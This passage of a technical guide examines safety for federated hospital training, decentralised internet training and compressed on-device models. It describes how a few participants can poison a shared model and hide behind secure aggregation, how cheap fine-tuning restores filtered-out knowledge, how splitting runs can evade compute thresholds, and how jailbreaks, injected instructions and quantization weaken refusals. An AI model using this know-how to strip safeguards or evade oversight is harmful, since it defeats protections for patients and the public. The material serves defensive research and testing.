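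The coordinator cannot see whether a hospital has deleted a file. Attestation could show that the hospital was running the approved training software, which deletes files automatically, but it would not reveal copies on other machines. The agreement therefore mainly gives the consortium grounds to exclude or sue a hospital that breaks it.

Testing between rounds gives the coordinator a chance to find problems before it sends out the next version. A full test every round would be slow, so the hospitals might run a short automatic test each round and a full one after rounds 10, 20 and 30. If a fault that only the full test can detect appears in round 11, the versions from rounds 11 to 19 will reach all twenty hospitals, making 180 faulty copies, before the test after round 20 detects it. A full test every five rounds would reduce this to 80.

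Covenant-72B suggests that frequent automatic checks are feasible. In each round, a validator program tested a sample of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions, and used the scores to choose contributors. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates per round and 16.9 were accepted. These checks measured usefulness and honest work, not safety, so a safety test between rounds would have to be added.

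The agreement should also name who has the power to stop training. A sensible arrangement lets any member of a small committee pause training before the next round but requires a majority to restart it. The committee can enforce a pause because the coordinator's server runs the rounds. It cannot take back the last version of the model, and the hospitals could in theory continue training on their own, so the agreement should forbid them from doing so.

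For the hospital case, the decisions would then look like this:

| Point in training | Who receives new weights | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | nobody | whether the hospitals may hold every version the plan will produce | all twenty hospitals and the coordinator |
| After each round | the hospitals | whether the new version passes the short test | the coordinator |
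| After rounds 10 and 20 | the hospitals | whether training continues after the full test | the committee |
| After round 30 | the hospitals | whether the final version is fit for use in the wards | the committee, then each hospital for itself |
| Publication | anyone | whether to make an ordinary repository release | all twenty hospitals and the coordinator |

Requiring all twenty hospitals to agree to publication gives each of them a veto. That seems right for a model trained on patient records, because no hospital can remove its influence from the weights once they are uploaded.

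### Training over the internet without a coordinator

All these replacements depend on someone who runs the rounds. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, examine training without that party. They use "distributed" for training across several distant sites under one coordinating organisation, and "decentralised" for training on community-provided computers with no central coordinator. In a fully decentralised run, new machines could join without anyone's approval, other machines would verify their work, and training would continue if any one of them failed. No system had achieved this when they wrote.

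The largest training runs over the internet still have organisers. The table gives each run's approximate size, with compute estimated as 6 × weights × training tokens, a common rule of thumb (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Run | Year | Weights | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | approved participants |
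| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | anyone with suitable hardware, at least eight Nvidia B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | anyone whose machine passed an admission check |

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026) disputes this in a press release, claiming it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. This is the company's own account, and the number of weights does not measure how much training the model received.

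Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, later made INTELLECT-2 by improving an existing model with 32 billion weights, using practice answers produced by over 800 machines. It then trained INTELLECT-3 centrally, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

Training runs open to strangers have so far still had an organiser. Covenant AI's team changed the learning rate during its run, and Pluralis controlled admission and two stages of its model. Each could presumably have ended its official run, but Covenant's participants would still have had the complete model, while Pluralis's contributors would have had only fragments.

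Kryś and colleagues worry most about accountability and shutdown. Ordinary open weights already make shutdown difficult, but running a powerful model at scale still requires specialised chips, usually in large data centres where a government can intervene. If a network trained and ran models without a coordinator, there might be no obvious party to hold responsible and no place to intervene. Developers in this field call this problem "no off-switch" and have no clear solution. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, but they point out that it could spread power more widely and make use of private data that owners will not hand over, which is also why the hospitals train together.

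Distributed training can also make compute thresholds harder to enforce. Some laws impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a certain number of operations, a rough proxy for what a model can do. A developer could try to avoid these duties by dividing a run among several cloud providers, and methods that need little communication make this easier. Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect a divided run if they shared information and checked who their customers were, but find progress on such checks too slow. The threshold can still apply to the total compute wherever the chips are, but it is hard to notice the run and find someone who has to report it.

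They still expect control over computing hardware to be useful. The new methods spread computation over more places without reducing the amount needed, and the largest companies can adopt any improvement that works. The fast memory in advanced chips also remains expensive. Export controls on chips should therefore remain partly effective.

The size of the runs so far supports this view. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models. Covenant-72B falls within Epoch AI's range for those runs. It scored 67.1% on a common test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model. Epoch AI found that internet runs were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but thought internet runs were unlikely to catch up this decade because their organisers would struggle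 to gather enough hardware.

Internet training runs can matter for regulation without catching up to the largest centralized runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, about twenty times the estimate for Covenant-72B. If the compute used in internet runs kept growing twentyfold a year, one could reach that threshold about a year after Covenant-72B.

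## Federated training: test and document a model whose data cannot be inspected

In the hospital case, the coordinator can pause training after any round, but it has to judge each new version without seeing the patient records used to train it. It therefore cannot remove dangerous material from the data before training, which is one of the most durable safeguards for open weights.

### What filtering achieves when the developer can read the data

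*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The filter searched every document for words from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these words and passed without further review. The strict version discarded the rest. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and let nearly half of them through. This review took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

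The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests but did far worse on the filtered subject. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The effect of filtering lasted for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training are usually undone in several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

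Filtering has two limits that matter for any release. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies with the question. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later estimated, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, that the 10,000-step attack costs less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable data. They also trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights without viral proteins, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Larger models lost more, which agrees with what *Shaping capabilities with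 token-level data filtering* (2026) found for language models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and cost at most about $80 even for the largest model.

O'Brien and colleagues expected obtaining the data to be the attacker's main obstacle, since the collection they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. The later study lacked this obstacle because protein sequences are freely available. The two results are consistent if filtering protects a model only while the removed material is hard to get. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still counts filtering among the most durable defences available, but recommends combining it with others.

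### Why the coordinator cannot filter

The coordinator receives only weight changes, which do not show what text produced them. It cannot search the records for blocked words or verify a hospital's claim to have done so.

The hospitals inherit any filtering that the base model's developer did. The Wikipedia result suggests that training on ordinary records would not undo it. But clinical notes are closer to biology than an encyclopedia is, so the consortium should test whether training on them does.

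Their own filter would have to look for other things, mainly patients' names and text that weakens refusals. *FedDetox* (2026) calls the second problem "unintended data poisoning", in which private messages full of distress or anger can damage a model's refusals even though nobody intends harm. Hospital records may well have the same effect because they contain notes about overdoses, violence and self-harm.

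### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

The coordinator could learn something by examining each hospital's weight changes separately, but *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) explains that these changes can reveal the records used in training. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the coordinator see only the sum of all hospitals' changes.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add up their changes to one weight, which are 3, 5 and −2 (in thousandths). Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its change and the other subtracts. The masks are 40 for A and B, 15 for A and C, and 70 for B and C.

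| Hospital | Its change | Its masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40 +15 | 58 |
| B | 5 | −40 +70 | 35 |
| C | −2 | −15 −70 | −87 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The coordinator receives 58, 35 and −87. The masks cancel in the sum, so it learns only that the total change is 6. Real systems use new masks for every weight and every round, drawn from such a large range that a single message looks like noise. If a hospital drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel, so practical protocols let the remaining hospitals reconstruct them. The protection also depends on the hospitals not colluding. If A and B tell the coordinator their changes, it can subtract them from 6 to find C's.

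The same protection also hides harmful changes. If C trained on bad data, the coordinator would still see only 6, which many harmless combinations could produce. *SecureFed* (2025) notes that the privacy guarantee can conceal malicious activity, and Xhemrishi and colleagues call the trade-off between security and privacy fundamental.

### How much damage a few participants can do

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that measured the damage. Ten participants fine-tuned Llama 2 7B together over 100 rounds, three of them on harmful data. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Both experiments used a classifier to estimate how many of the model's answers to harmful requests were safe. The table gives the results for one combination of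 datasets that both teams tested.

| Share of safe answers | Ye and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful participants | 66% | 76% |
| Three of ten harmful, no defence | 26% | 15% |
| Best older defence | 28% | 21% |
| Best new defence | 84% | 77% |

Even two harmful participants out of ten reduced the share to 21% in the newer experiment. Twenty hospitals that know each other are less likely to include an attacker, but a hospital with faulty software could cause similar damage by accident.

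The older defences compare the participants' updates and give less influence to unusual ones. Ye and colleagues explain that this fails because learning to answer harmful questions and learning to answer ordinary ones both teach a model to answer directly and in detail, so the updates look alike. They report in their abstract that these defences improved safety by at most 4 percentage points. Their results include gains of up to 5 points on this measure and 15 on a cruder one that searches for certain phrases, but the defences never came close to restoring the lost safety.

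Their own defence repairs the combined model and leaves the updates alone. After the last round, the coordinator fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples of helpful answers and refusals written by another language model. The model remained about as helpful as before. This works with secure aggregation because the coordinator needs only the combined model. But it doesn't show who caused the problem, and it produces ordinary trained refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove.

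Tao and colleagues do try to identify the harmful participants. They first train a small classifier on labelled examples of harmful and harmless updates, then use it to reduce the influence of participants whose updates look harmful. It can succeed where the older methods fail because it has learned to recognise harmful updates. However, its training examples came from other parts of the same datasets, so the experiment is weaker evidence that it would catch unfamiliar kinds of harm. The classifier may also need retraining for each base model. The best version relies on a second adapter that each participant trains only for inspection, and a dishonest participant could presumably train it on harmless data. Most importantly for the hospitals, the method needs every participant's individual update, which secure aggregation hides.

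Too many refusals can also cause harm. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes participants who teach a federated model to refuse requests about a chosen group, such as lawyers. A test of only harmful requests would miss this, so the hospitals' test also needs legitimate requests, such as one to summarise the notes on an overdose.

### Refusals fall after round 12

Suppose the hospitals accept a compromise in which the coordinator sees four sums, each covering a group of five hospitals. The coordinator's short test includes 200 harmful requests. The model refuses 92% of them after round 11 but only 73% after round 12.

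The coordinator has not yet sent out the new version, so it can discard it. It then builds four trial versions by adding each group's average change to the model from round 11. The versions for groups A, B and C refuse between 91% and 93% of the requests, and the version for group D refuses 44%. (With 200 requests, a difference of three or four points could be chance, but this one could not.)

At least one of the five hospitals in group D therefore caused the fall. The coordinator cannot tell which, or whether the reason was malice, a software fault or unusually distressing records. It can continue from round 11 without group D, but that may exclude up to four hospitals that did not cause the fall.

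Xhemrishi and colleagues narrow this down by placing participants in overlapping groups, testing each group's combined update, and inferring from the pattern of results which participants are likely to be harmful. Laboratories use the same idea when they pool blood samples to save tests. In the hospital case, all twenty hospitals would resend their round 12 changes in four new groups, each with two hospitals from one old group and one from each of the other three. If group D and one new group fail the test, the one or two hospitals in both groups become the main suspects.

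Overlapping groups can weaken privacy. If two groups had four hospitals in common, the coordinator could subtract one sum from the other and get the difference between two hospitals' changes. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the privacy equals that of secure aggregation among *r* participants, where *r* is the smallest number of participants whose changes the coordinator can isolate by combining the sums it sees. For the two groupings here, *r* is still 5, so the second grouping does not weaken privacy by this measure. A third grouping would need the same check.

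Tracing can still fail. A dishonest hospital could send a harmless change the second time. If all four groups contain a hospital that sends harmful changes, every group fails and the results don't show which hospitals are responsible. The method comes from experiments with image classifiers, so its error rates may not apply to a language model.

*SMTFL* (2025) adds a step the hospitals could include in their agreement. If a group test identifies a suspect, a majority of participants can vote to decrypt that participant's update. The method reportedly finds harmful participants with over 95% accuracy and wrongly accuses at most 5% of honest ones. With twenty hospitals, that could mean one false accusation, and decryption exposes information about the accused hospital's patients. The agreement should therefore require a repeat test before the vote.

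### Checks that run where the records are

The coordinator cannot filter the hospitals' records itself, so it supplies one filter program that each hospital runs on its own records before training. *FedDetox* proposes local filtering for devices too small to run standard safety classifiers. A hospital's servers can run a larger classifier than those devices can.

Attestation can show that the filter ran in a protected area of the hospital's processor. The signed statement should include the hashes of the filter and the record file, and the number of records removed. The same protected program has to pass the remaining records directly to training, or the hospital could filter one file and train on another. Attestation cannot show that the records are genuine or that the filter catches what it should. The consortium can measure the filter's error rate by running it on invented records with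 known problems.

Confidential federated computation uses the same hardware on the coordinator's side. Each hospital encrypts its weight changes and releases the key only to a protected area of the coordinator's server, after attestation confirms which program is running there. That program can inspect every update, leave out suspicious ones and release only the sum of the rest. A classifier like the one built by Tao and colleagues could then work without showing any individual update to the coordinator's staff. In principle, this removes most of the conflict between privacy and detection. But the hospitals have to trust the chip maker and check the program carefully, because a flaw in it could expose the updates of all twenty hospitals.

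Hospitals that do not want to rely on a chip maker could split the coordinator's work between two servers run by different organisations. *SecureFed* describes one such scheme, ELSA, which can detect harmful updates while keeping them private as long as the two organisations do not collude.

### Differential privacy

Even with secure aggregation, the finished model may repeat text from a patient's record. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens with a model trained on mathematical texts. Given the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 training documents and ten attempts to continue each one, the model reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on them. If the same rate applied to the hospitals' 240,000 records, the model would reproduce more than 3,000 of them, although an attacker would need to know how each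 record begins.

Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data. This is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can influence the result. Let *X* and *X′* be two datasets that differ only in one patient's records. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ S) + δ

ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 1, adding or removing a patient can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. If ε is 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the formal guarantee is weak, even if the method resists known attacks well in practice. To provide the guarantee, the training software limits how much any one patient's records can change the weights, then adds random noise.

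Privacy loss adds up over the training rounds. If each of the 30 rounds has an ε of 0.5, simple addition gives a total of 15, though more careful methods give a lower figure. If the guarantee is set for each record rather than for each patient, a patient with forty records has much weaker protection. Adding more noise improves privacy but makes the model less accurate, especially for rare diseases, which have few records.

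Differential privacy limits what the model learns from one patient, but the model still learns patterns, harmful or not, that appear in thousands of a hospital's records, so differential privacy does not replace filtering. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator cannot see whether a hospital applied the limit and added its share of the noise, so this step needs attestation too.

### Shared tests and a card that separates kinds of evidence

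Some tests need no access to training data. The coordinator can test the model on a shared set of harmful requests, legitimate requests that look harmful, and invented patient records. Each hospital can also test the model on real records it kept out of training and report only the scores.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) uses local scores of this kind to detect harmful participants. Each participant tests the combined model on its own data and reports the error, which the coordinator uses to update that participant's reputation. Those with the best reputations train the next version. This method is compatible with secure aggregation because it evaluates only the combined model. However, a hospital could report false scores, and an honest hospital with unusual patients might report poor ones. The consortium should therefore investigate a poor score before excluding anyone.

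Each hospital should also sign a data statement that lists the kinds of records, the years and languages they cover, the groups of patients who are missing, the method for removing names, and the number of records the filter rejected. Exact counts for a rare disease could identify patients, so the hospital should round or omit them.

These statements go into the model card. The safety card proposed by Chae and colleagues covers where a model came from and what shaped it, but the coordinator knows some of this information only because the hospitals supplied it. The card should therefore give the status of each claim. In the example below, "verified" means anyone with the weights and the test can repeat the check, "attested" means a processor signed a statement, and "declared" means a hospital vouches for the claim.

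| Claim about the version after round 30 | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses 91% of the shared harmful requests | verified | the coordinator's test |
| 2% of summaries of real records contain a serious error | declared | scores reported by the hospitals |
| Seventeen hospitals ran the approved filter | attested | signed statements from their processors |
| Three other hospitals ran the same filter | declared | their data statements |
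| The training files contain genuine records | declared | data statements from all twenty hospitals |
| The model cannot reproduce a patient's record | not established | extraction tests can find leaks but not rule them out |

The card should include the hash of the version it describes and identify the test set. If the consortium keeps the test questions private so that nobody can train on them, it can let an outside evaluator repeat the test, and the card should name that evaluator.

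### When a hospital withdraws

Suppose a hospital leaves after round 18 and wants its patients' data out of the model. The coordinator cannot subtract the hospital's changes, because secure aggregation has hidden them. Even if the coordinator knew them, subtracting them would not be enough, because in every later round the other hospitals trained a model that already included them.

Retraining without the departing hospital is the most reliable remedy. The consortium returns to the base model and repeats all 18 rounds with the remaining nineteen hospitals, for a total of 342 local training runs. If the departing hospital had joined only in round 10, the coordinator could restart from the version saved after round 9 and repeat only nine rounds. The coordinator should therefore keep its own copy of the last version before each new member joins, even if the hospitals have to delete theirs.

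Unlearning is meant to make an existing model forget certain material through further training or direct changes to its weights. It takes much less computation than retraining, but O'Brien and colleagues describe current methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and hard to evaluate. Further fine-tuning can often restore the forgotten knowledge, so a consortium that publishes its weights should not present unlearning as deletion. It could serve as a temporary measure during retraining. The departing hospital would have to help test the result, since only it has the records to check for.

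A consortium can also plan for withdrawal by keeping each participant's contribution in a separate part of the model, as FlexOlmo does. Shi and colleagues began with a public model of 7 billion weights and simulated seven data owners. Each owner added a module and trained it on private data while the public part stayed fixed. Because every module was trained to work with the same public model, the team could combine them without joint training on the private data. A router chooses which modules process each token.

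An owner can withdraw by having its module removed. This also removes the influence of the owner's data, because no other part of the model has trained on it. An optional step that tunes the router on public texts resembling each owner's data may leave a faint trace. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news, while its performance on unrelated tasks stayed about the same.

With all its modules, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. In a smaller comparison, FlexOlmo with three added modules scored 47.8. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much.

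The model's size would be a problem for the hospitals. FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights in total, with about 4.3 billion in each of its seven added modules. Adding twenty modules of that size instead would produce a model with about 93 billion weights, compared with the 8 billion the hospitals planned. Several hospitals could share a module, but if one withdrew, the others in its group would have to retrain.

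Secure aggregation also can't protect separate modules, because each module is a single owner's contribution. The coordinator can test one hospital's module for lost refusals and remove it, but anyone with the module can also try to extract that hospital's records. In the extraction test, even the combined FlexOlmo model reproduced 0.7% of the documents. Hospitals that choose this design therefore need differential privacy more than those that average their changes.

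None of these remedies affects copies that have already left the consortium. The participant agreement should state before the first round which remedy applies, who pays for it, and how soon the remaining hospitals must stop using the old version. It should also set a pre-publication deadline for withdrawal.

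## On-device models: test the version that ships

The hospitals' coordinator can at least test the weights the hospitals will run, but a device manufacturer often ships a different file from the one the developer tested. The manufacturer compresses the model to fit the device's memory, adds adapters for particular tasks, and runs the result on several chips with different software. Any of these steps can change how the model responds to a harmful request, so a test of the original is only weak evidence about the product.

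### How 60 GB becomes 17 GB

The memory a model needs depends on how many weights it has and how many bits each one takes up:

memory in GB = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 GB at 16 bits per weight and 15 GB at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are larger. In one common format, each group of 64 weights shares a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, which adds half a bit per weight and raises the total to about 17 GB.

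Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model for people's own computers, on 10 August 2026 under an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Its weights take up 55.7 GB at 16 bits, according to Meta's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). For graphics cards with 24 and 32 GB of memory, Meta offers two compressed files of 16.8 and 19.7 GB, which have their own model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. Meta calls both files "4-bit", but they average about 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight because some parts of the model keep 5 or 6 bits.

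The rest of the memory goes to the part of the model that reads images (1.4 GB), an optional helper model that speeds up writing (1.6 GB), and stored data for the conversation, at about 52 KiB per token. The longest supported conversation needs less than the 7 GB this rate implies, because most layers keep only the last 2,048 tokens. A laptop with 16 GB of memory cannot hold even the smaller file, so its manufacturer would need a smaller model or stronger compression.

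### What Meta measured on the compressed files

Meta's team first compared compression methods by how well each version predicted text and code, then ran the best candidates on 15 reasoning and agent tasks. The 16-bit model averaged 75.7%, the larger compressed file 75.6% and the smaller one 74.8%. This is good evidence that compression left the model's abilities almost intact, but it doesn't show whether the model still refuses the same requests. The card for the compressed files lists the same safety scores as the technical report, without stating which version produced them.

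The software around the weights matters too. Early copies of Meta's compressed files contained a faulty chat template (the text that frames each conversation for the model), which could give the model two conflicting instructions about how long to reason. Meta corrected the template and asked people to download the files again, but anyone still using an early copy has the faulty version. Meta also warns that a model that runs out of room for its reasoning returns no answer and no error message. In a safety test, an evaluator could mistake that empty response for a refusal.

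Others also make their own versions. For example, Vontra's *Muse Glimmer 30B oQ8* is a 33.4 GB, 8-bit conversion for Apple computers. Meta's tests do not cover such files, so a manufacturer that installs one has to do its own testing.

### What compression does to refusals

Compression can change a model's behavior, by accident or design. Recent findings differ on how often this happens, in large part because of differences in compression method.

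Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined the common shortcut of testing a compressed model's safety only if its quality has dropped. He made 45 compressed versions of six models with up to 7 billion weights. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by between 11 and 68 percentage points while quality rose or fell by no more than about 2 points. The table groups the versions by method. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample texts to decide how to round the weights. Q4_K_M, from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

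| Method | Versions | Refusals fell but quality held | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 |
| llama.cpp, 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| llama.cpp, 2 or 3 bits | 12 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

A language model judged the answers for the last column, so it differs somewhat from the direct refusal counts behind the ten cases. The quality scores also look unreliable. The smallest Llama model gained 8 points after compression, which probably reflects how the score measures similarity to reference texts more than any improvement in the model. This supports the paper's main point, since a manufacturer who relied on this score would have approved a version that had lost most of its refusals.

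Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found smaller changes in both directions. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B then gave harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The increase estimated from human labels was larger, at 19 points, but with a range of 6 to 33.

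In the other test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them before compression and 34.8% after. The compressed model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the lower rate isn't clearly an improvement. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test, and neither did any of the 8-bit versions.

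To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. These moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the effect, and scaling them changed it roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on which way the individual weights are rounded, and the number of bits does not predict it. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that random noise and hardware faults may also weaken refusals. Kaya's results suggest that random errors of this size don't shift results in a consistent direction, although they could still weaken refusals on a particular device.

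Q4_K_M changed refusals little in both studies. This is mildly reassuring for Muse Glimmer, whose smaller file uses a modified form of Q4_K_M. However, the largest model in either study had about a quarter as many weights as Muse Glimmer, and Kadadekar rejected one of his six Q4_K_M versions after further checks. The name of a method also isn't enough to predict the result. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 23 percentage points less often, whereas Kaya's default 4-bit version of the same model became more cautious with jailbreaks.

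The choice of sample texts may also matter. *Q-resafe* (2025) describes tests of models compressed with ordinary texts, texts that encourage obedience, or openly harmful texts. Developers can also use compression to repair a model. *Q-realign* (2026) reports restoring the safety training of a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights during quantization, in under 40 minutes on a single gaming graphics card.

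### Pruning and distillation

Pruning shrinks a model by removing weights. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues, which found that pruning significantly damaged a model's trustworthiness even when it removed only half of the weights. In the same study, moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness.

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, a more capable model that it keeps on its own servers. To help carry over the refusals, Meta also trained Muse Glimmer on examples of safe behaviour generated by Muse Spark, after discarding those in which the model obeyed an attacker, refused a legitimate task or failed to finish it. Meta then added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded safe behaviour.

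In one test, an attacker hid instructions in the material the model was working on and could revise them several times. The attack succeeded against the smaller model in 28.4% of cases, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma4-31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The comparison does not include Muse Spark, so it does not show how much resistance the smaller model lost in distillation. A distilled model is best treated as a new model, with its own full set of tests.

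### Adapters and base updates

An adapter lets a manufacturer offer several specialised functions without storing several models. If *W* is one of the base model's grids of weights, the device calculates with

W + B·A

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller grids that make up the adapter. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, *W* contains about 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter might replace none of them and add 131,072, which is less than 1%.

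Training fits *B* and *A* to one particular *W*. If the manufacturer updates the base to *W′*, the device calculates with *W′* + *B*·*A*, a combination that nobody has trained or tested. It may work well, produce nonsense, or answer fluently but with fewer refusals, which is the hardest of the three to notice.

When Apple opened its on-device model of about 3 billion weights to app developers in 2025, it told them that each adapter works with only one version of the model and that they would have to train a new one for each new version. This prevents an adapter from running unnoticed on a base it was not tested with. But every base update creates work for all developers with adapters and makes their earlier test results obsolete, because both the base and the adapter have changed.

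Compression can cause the same mismatch even without an update. If a manufacturer trains an adapter on the 16-bit model and attaches it to the 4-bit version, the adapter runs on weights it was not trained with. The manufacturer should train the adapter on the compressed base where possible, and should always test the adapter and compressed base together.

### Filters on the device

A filter that checks requests and answers can make up for some lost refusals. Meta strongly recommends adding guardrails to Muse Glimmer and evaluated the model combined with such filters. But the model's list of released files contains no filter, so people who download it do not get the whole system that Meta tested.

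A filter on a laptop has to share limited memory with the model, while one on a server can use as much memory as the company is willing to pay for. At 4 bits per weight, a filter with 1 billion weights takes up 0.5 GB and one with 8 billion takes up 4 GB, which may be as much as the writing assistant itself. The filter also needs testing in its compressed form, since rounding can change its decisions.

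Filters also cause delay. Meta measured Muse Glimmer at about 24 tokens a second on an Apple M4 Max without the helper model, so a 300-token answer takes nearly 13 seconds. If the filter waits for the complete answer, the user sees nothing for that long. If it checks the text in pieces, the user may read part of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

False alarms are a bigger problem at scale. Suppose the ten million laptops each handle 20 requests a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 200 million requests a day, including 20,000 harmful ones. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 18,000 harmful requests and about 2 million legitimate ones, or 111 false alarms for every correct one. To have only one false alarm per correct one, the filter would need a false alarm rate of about 0.009%. The manufacturer receives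 no logs from an offline assistant, so it has to learn about false alarms from complaints or from users who agree to share their data.

As with any downloaded model, a determined owner can switch the filter off or open the weights in another program. The manufacturer should therefore test each configuration without the filter to assess misuse and with it to assess everyday use.

### Sixty configurations

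In the laptop case, suppose the writing assistant has 8 billion weights. The manufacturer compresses each weight to 8, 6 or 4 bits, depending on the laptop's memory. The laptops use four different chips, and the assistant has five adapters, for proofreading, summaries, rewriting, e-mail replies and translation. That makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 configurations.

The chips count separately because they may need different software and file formats. Kaya found that the Q4_K_M format in llama.cpp left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour unchanged, but a version for Apple's MLX software changed it, despite using the same number of bits per weight. The manufacturer can treat two chips as one if they run the same file and give identical answers to, say, a few hundred requests with randomness turned off.

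Tests of dangerous knowledge do not have to be repeated sixty times. Compression usually makes a model slightly less capable, so the 16-bit model's result is a reasonable upper estimate for the compressed versions. An adapter trained on new technical material would need its own test. Refusal rates can rise or fall, so refusals need to be tested on the versions that ship.

Individual answers are unstable, which affects how large these tests have to be. In Kaya's experiments, even 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of requests, although the overall rates stayed about the same. The manufacturer should therefore give both versions the same requests and compare the rates. With *n* requests, of which a share *c* gets a different verdict after compression, the 90% margin of error is roughly

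1.645 × √(c/n)

If *c* is 20%, the margin is 3 percentage points for a full test with 600 harmful requests and 7.4 for a spot test with 100. A spot test is therefore precise enough to detect a collapse in refusals, but not to show that a change is small.

Twenty full tests are enough to cover every pairing of chip and adapter, chip and compression level, and adapter and compression level. The table shows one such plan, with the number of bits in each cell. Half of the cells use 4 bits because that level carries the most risk.

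| Chip | Proofreading | Summaries | Rewriting | E-mail replies | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The other forty configurations get spot tests, but any that will run on a large share of the laptops should get a full test. If a full test also includes 400 legitimate requests and a spot test 50, the plan needs 26,000 answers instead of 60,000, plus 5,000 from the 16-bit model with each adapter for comparison.

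This plan can miss a fault that appears only with one combination of chip, adapter and compression level, unless the fault is large enough for a spot test to catch. Kadadekar's screening method could help by measuring changes in the wording of a model's refusals, such as whether they start to open in many different ways. Of the 45 versions he tested, it flagged all ten dangerous ones and left 23 in a low-risk group. He set the threshold on those same 45 versions, so the manufacturer would have to set its own. Any configuration with unusual wording or a drop of more than 7 points in refusals should get a full test.

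Before testing starts, the manufacturer should write down which results block shipping. A reasonable set of rules would be:

- The 16-bit model fails the manufacturer's own standard with that adapter. (A compressed version that behaves just like a bad original is still bad.)
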